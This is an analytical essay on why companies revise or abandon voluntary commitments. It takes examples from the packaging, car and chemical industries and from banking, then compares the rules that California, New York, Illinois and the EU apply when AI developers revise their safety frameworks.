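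Coca-Cola also dropped its goal of selling a quarter of its drinks in reusable packaging by 2030. These revisions were public, and most came years before the old targets were due. By then Coca-Cola had several years of figures, so it probably knew roughly how far behind it was. A company that expects to miss a target by a wide margin has good reason to announce a new one early, when the change looks like planning rather than failure.

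Some companies met their targets. The clothing retailer H&M promised to use 25% less plastic packaging by 2025 than in 2018, and reported passing that mark in 2021. Its task was probably easier than Coca-Cola's, since a shop can often replace a plastic bag with a paper one, while a drinks company needs a new supply of recycled bottles. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning, H&M may have kept its promise because it required little change.

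Companies also needed help from others to keep these promises. A bottle is hard to recycle where nobody collects it, and recycled plastic often costs more than new. But companies knew this when they chose their targets, and some had resisted deposit schemes, which increase the number of bottles people return.

### Whether the threat of law made the difference

If the theory of Maxwell and colleagues explained everything, companies would have kept their promises where a law was likely and dropped them where it was not. The record is less tidy:

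| Promise | How likely a law seemed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European cars | Likely, with a stated trigger | Missed by 12 grams, and a law followed |
| 33/50 | No threat tied to the programme, but other laws covered many of the chemicals | Target met early, cause disputed |
| Responsible Care | A general fear after Bhopal | Members improved no faster than others |
| Banks | Unlikely in the United States, more likely in Europe | Alliance closed five years before its 2030 targets |
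| Packaging | Likely in Europe, uncertain elsewhere | Expected failure of the main target, with many revisions |

Car makers missed their target even though they faced the clearest threat, while companies in 33/50 met theirs without facing a specific one. But the car makers' target was much harder. They had to redesign products that customers wanted to be bigger and faster, whereas some chemical companies needed only to continue what they were doing. The threat may have made car makers try harder, though nobody can observe how much they would have cut without it.

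Comparing members of a single agreement is more informative because they all made the same promise. American banks left the climate alliance first, just as new climate laws became less likely in the United States. Most large banks in the EU, where climate rules were stricter, stayed until the end. The theory predicts this pattern, although American banks also faced more hostility for staying.

The 33/50 programme offers weaker support. The studies that Vidovic and Khanna review found that plants with more inspections or penalties under air pollution law were more likely to join. But one found that plants were less likely to join in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. That seems to conflict with what Maxwell and colleagues found, but they measured how much companies cut their releases, not whether they joined a programme. A plant might cut its pollution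 because it fears local activists and still avoid a voluntary programme that those activists would dismiss as public relations.

The threat of a law made the biggest difference after a promise had failed. When European car makers fell behind, the Commission had already said what it would do, had yearly figures to justify it and could propose a law, whereas no government stepped in to enforce the banks' promise when they left their alliance. The threat against car makers was imperfect, because the EU took more than two years to pass the law and several more to apply it fully. Car makers could reasonably have concluded that missing the target would bring limits they could accept.

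King and Lenox describe another industry in which the threat seems to have worked better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies created an institute to inspect one another's plants. The government's nuclear regulator backed the institute, like a "gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But there were few nuclear companies, and regulation protected them from much of the competition that tempts companies to cut corners.

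The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the theory. A credible threat of law probably makes companies do more, but it does not ensure that they keep a difficult promise. The threat also has to last until the deadline, and an election can weaken it suddenly. There has been an election since AI companies promised safety measures in 2023, when new laws seemed more likely.

### How far AI resembles these industries

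Governments could measure what the car makers and chemical companies had promised. An official test measures a car's emissions in grams per kilometre, and two engineers will get nearly the same result. No comparable unit exists for how well an AI model's safeguards work or how likely the model is to act against its developers, so an AI company can miss its target by a wide margin and nobody can prove it. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible even in many industrial sectors, because few have to report so much.

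AI also changes faster. The European car agreement ran for ten years, so the Commission could watch the trend for most of that time before deciding whether to act. An AI model can be released and retired before regulators finish evaluating its developer's promise. Even Anthropic's risk reports, which are far more frequent than the car makers' annual figures, may not be frequent enough to keep up with the technology.

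The harms were also better understood in the older cases. Companies in 33/50 knew that mercury was poisonous. A company that halved its releases could be fairly sure it had made people safer, and one that missed its goal could not plausibly claim that the danger had turned out not to be real. AI companies disagree about which dangers are real and which safeguards help, so they have better reasons to revise their promises than the car makers had, but they can also more easily excuse revisions that aren't justified.

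A further difference is that pollution usually does its damage gradually. If car makers reach 152 grams instead of 140, they still deliver most of the benefit they promised. But a safeguard against stealing a dangerous model may give little protection if it is only 70% finished when someone tries to steal the model. Narrowly missing a deadline could therefore matter much more in AI, although it would matter less for most promises, such as publishing a report.

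AI commitments are easier to monitor because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, compared with the 1,294 that joined 33/50. Outsiders can follow each company closely, as the nuclear institute did with its members, and a company can't easily hide in an industry average as a European car maker could. But AI companies compete much harder than the nuclear companies did.

We also can't infer from these cases how often companies keep voluntary promises. Famous failures attract more journalists and researchers than routine successes, and the collapse of a 140-member banking alliance is more newsworthy than a retailer using fewer plastic bags. Researchers also favour programmes with good data. Vidovic and Khanna chose 33/50 partly because it had a measurable goal and reliable records, so the programmes that researchers study probably have clearer goals and better records than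 most. The survey of emissions targets by Jiang, Kim and Lu partly avoids this problem because it wasn't limited to famous cases, and it found a success rate of 61%, much higher than those cases suggest.

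## Rules that make a revision answerable

Some revisions are necessary, so forbidding them would keep bad commitments along with good ones. Governments and companies have instead tried to make revisions harder to hide or misuse. A company may have to publish its reasons, get someone else's approval, wait before a looser rule applies, or answer in court for what it told people about the old rule.

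### Publishing the change and the reasons

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a "material modification" to the framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that misses the deadline or fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

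SB 53 lets companies decide what to promise but makes it illegal to break a promise quietly. A company may still revise a promise openly if it explains the change. A company that can't or won't keep a promise therefore has a reason to revise it openly.

However, SB 53's 30 days start when the company makes the change. A company that loosened a rule eight days before releasing a model, as Anthropic did in May 2025, could wait until 22 days after the release to publish the new rule. Readers might notice sooner, because the company must summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model. Anthropic promises more than the law requires, which is to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

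A company could also avoid giving a justification by calling a change a clarification, because the law doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). The law sets no standard for the justification either, so a sentence about the company's evolving understanding might be enough. The penalty for one violation is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

The most important way around the rule may be to keep two documents. Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. If the law applies only to the compliance document, a company can weaken its more ambitious voluntary policy without having to explain the change to California. But SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing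 catastrophic risks, so a judge could decide that the voluntary policy is one too.

New York and Illinois have copied the 30-day rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois gives companies another year before some of the main duties apply. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current version of the state's RAISE Act, creates an office to implement the law and provides for further rules. The office might use those rules to define a material change.

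Illinois also requires independent audits, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as its main difference from the other two states. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks every year whether the company has complied with its framework and the related rules. The auditor's report describes any material deviation and the reason for it, and the company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The audits should make undisclosed breaches much easier to detect. However, a company that wants to do less than its framework requires can still pass if it loosens the framework first and publishes a justification.

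The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign agree to keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their frameworks, and to send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The office therefore learns of a change sooner than a regulator in California might, but the public may get only a summary. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025.

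The table compares these rules. The Illinois penalties come from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

| Rule | When the duty starts | Who learns of a change, and when | Required audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The public, within 30 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The public, within 30 days | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
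| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | The public, within 30 days | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | On signing, from 2025 | The AI Office, within five business days | None for changes to a framework | None in the Code; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

### Approval by someone other than management

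An outside body can block a revision before it takes effect only if its approval is required. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't block changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the board only has to consult it. Version 3.2 gave the Trust a say over outside reviews, which helps it find out whether a Risk Report is sound but doesn't let it stop the board from changing the rules for the next report.

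The Trust can veto a Risk Report when a comparison with rivals plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic could therefore avoid the veto by presenting another reason as the decisive one.

The Trust's greatest influence is over the board. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it gave the trustees power to choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they choose their successors after consulting the company. The 2023 terms also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

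At OpenAI, management approves changes to the Preparedness Framework and the board may reverse them. The board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the Safety and Security Committee from among its own members. Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025 that this committee could demand more safeguards or halt a release even when the release met OpenAI's risk thresholds. This power is valuable because management can't remove it by loosening a threshold. But if the committee doesn't intervene, the looser threshold applies, whereas a rule requiring prior approval would keep the old one in force until the change was approved.

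The White House accord doesn't give the independent board committees a vote on changes to a company's safety framework. Each board also designates its own committee, which may limit the committee's independence. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace directors who obstruct him.

Requiring board approval has not prevented large withdrawals from commitments. Anthropic's board had to approve the February 2026 rewrite that dropped the promise to pause. The board may have been right to approve it, but directors have a duty to the company as well as to the public, and they depend on management for much of their information. A company would find it harder to ignore a body that could publish its disagreement.

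A company can also avoid asking for approval by reinterpreting a rule instead of changing it. The staff member responsible for Anthropic's policy proposes amendments to the board but also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so many disputes over wording could end without a board vote. Requiring staff to send the approving body any interpretation that favours a pending release would close part of this gap, though staff would still have to recognise that they were interpreting the rule.

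### Waiting before a looser rule applies

US securities law deals with a similar problem. Company executives often know things that other investors don't, so many arrange their share sales in advance through a trading plan. An executive could abuse such a plan by changing it after learning of bad news. Since 2023, directors and senior officers who change the size, price or timing of planned trades have had to wait at least 90 days before trading under the new plan. They can still change their plans, but the wait means they gain much less from doing so in response to news that other investors don't have.

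A safety framework could require similar notice. A company that had to announce any loosening 30 days ahead would have to apply the old text to models released in the meantime. Of the eight revisions of Anthropic's policy, five came less than 30 days before the next major model release, and a sixth may have. With 60 days' notice, the old text would have applied to the next major model in all eight cases. One of these revisions made the policy stricter, so a sensible rule would let companies tighten their requirements at once.

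No leading AI company appears to have adopted a notice period for loosening its framework. Anthropic's promise to publish changes by their effective date comes closest, but it still allows changes without advance notice. The state laws don't require advance notice either.

Another proposal would forbid a company from loosening its policy while it is assessing a model that the change would affect. This targets the suspicious cases, but frequent releases make it hard to apply. Between 2 April and 23 July 2026, Anthropic announced new models about every 23 days on average. If each assessment took that long, the company would almost always be assessing something and could hardly ever loosen its policy. It could avoid this restriction by defining an assessment so narrowly that it began only a few days before a release.

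A third possibility is to apply looser rules only to later models, such as those the company has not yet started training. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4 would have needed the stronger protection against insiders that Anthropic had just removed. A company might avoid this rule by calling a heavily modified model a new one. SB 53 has the same weakness, since it has each developer explain how it decides when a model is different enough to need a new report. Security rules are also hard to apply model by model when the same staff and computers handle several of them.

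Any timing rule needs an exception for requirements that turn out to be impossible or dangerous. If Anthropic had been required to wait 60 days before dropping its sixfold safety margin, it still could not have measured the margin. Someone outside the company would need to approve the exception, or the company could claim one whenever a rule became inconvenient.

### Liability for misleading statements

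Consumer-protection law applies to what a company led people to believe, whereas the rules so far apply to the revision itself. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If an AI company claims to have a safeguard that it doesn't have, the FTC may have a good case. A case would be much harder to bring against a company that meant to keep its promise and later announced that it wouldn't.

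An older privacy case shows that the law can sometimes apply to open revisions too. In 2004, the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. The company had since rewritten its privacy policy to allow the practice and applied the new policy to information it had already collected. The FTC called this retroactive change unfair. In the settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

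The comparison with AI is imperfect because Gateway's customers had handed over their information under the old terms, so it was clear whom the company had wronged. A promise to pause mostly protects people who have bought nothing from the AI developer. A business customer who chose a model because of the developer's safety policy might have a better claim, but would have to show that the policy affected the purchase.

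On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. An inquiry doesn't mean the agency has found a violation, and it isn't publicly known whether this one will examine revised or abandoned promises. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, whose task includes keeping America in the lead in the technology, according to Crowell & Moring. That could make him more reluctant to bring a case that slows the leading companies.

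Securities law protects investors, so it applies to a safety promise when the promise matters to the value of the shares. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable for a material false statement in its registration documents even if the mistake was honest. Listed companies normally have some protection for predictions that come with adequate warnings, but that protection doesn't cover an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to describe its delayed training accurately in the document it filed in October 2026.

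Courts are less willing to punish vague statements of good intentions. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard shareholders that the company had misled them by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it. The court treated the code as a statement of aspirations rather than a guarantee that everyone followed it. The same reasoning may protect AI companies that say they "aim" or "strive" to do something.

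SB 53 fills part of this gap. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a company is following its framework, and the attorney general can enforce this without finding a customer or investor who lost money. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. This defence protects an honest forecast, but it shouldn't protect a company that keeps claiming to follow a rule after its staff have stopped.

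### Binding dates move too

Governments also revise their deadlines. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start of its main duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The law that postponed those duties came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to begin, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

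The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Without them, companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and some might have paid for systems they later had to replace. The Commission originally wanted the duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards were available, with final dates in case they never were. The EU chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for but could again arrive before the standards are ready.

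Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, argued that the Commission's wider package of changes weakened people's protection. The delay left applicants for jobs and loans without the new safeguards for another 16 months, although companies were already using AI systems for these decisions. It also favoured companies that had put off preparing over those that had prepared on time. The missing standards were a good reason for some delay but a weaker reason to postpone duties that companies could have met without them, such as keeping records.

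New York renegotiated its law even earlier. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that text similar to California's law replaced much of the original bill.

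Some of these changes also made the law more lenient. The maximum penalties had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so the amendments cut them by 90%. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. New York still requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

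The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to require annual outside audits from 2030, a date meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law omits this requirement. In autumn 2026, however, the state enacted laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

A binding deadline therefore gives less certainty than it seems to, but changing one is still harder than changing a voluntary promise. The EU needed eight months to get from proposal to law, and its parliament and member governments had to agree. Opponents could read the proposal and lobby against it during that time. Companies can lobby for a weaker law, but they can't change it on their own. Anthropic needed nobody else's consent when it postponed its security study in May 2026.

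### Whether strict rules discourage promises

Companies may respond to all these rules by promising less. Suppose a strong promise would bring a company 5 units of benefit in recruits and public trust, and there is a 40% chance that the company will later want to revise it. If revising it would lose the company 3 units, the expected loss is 1.2 and the promise is worth making. If lawsuits and delays raise the loss to 15, the expected loss is 6 and the company does better to promise nothing.

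If missing a dated goal on Anthropic's roadmap could lead to a $1 million penalty, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to set easier goals or keep them private. The public would then lose useful information about what the company is trying to do and how far it has got.

Part of the reply is that people may rely on a strong promise that the company later drops. If stricter rules lead the company to promise only what it expects to do, recruits and legislators will at least know what they can rely on. They can then press for more, whereas the stronger promise might have led them to think they already had it.

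This reply works only if somebody can demand more when companies offer too little. A law could do this by setting a minimum that companies can't revise away. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but it doesn't specify how strict the company has to be on any of them. A company could therefore make weak commitments on all ten subjects and still follow its framework.

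Lawmakers can also limit the discouragement by treating experimental goals differently from firm promises. A company could label a goal experimental and give it an expiry date, after which it would have to report the result but would face no penalty for failing. The notice periods and approvals would apply only when it loosened a promise it had presented as firm. Companies would be tempted to label everything experimental, but recruits and legislators could see the label before relying on the promise.
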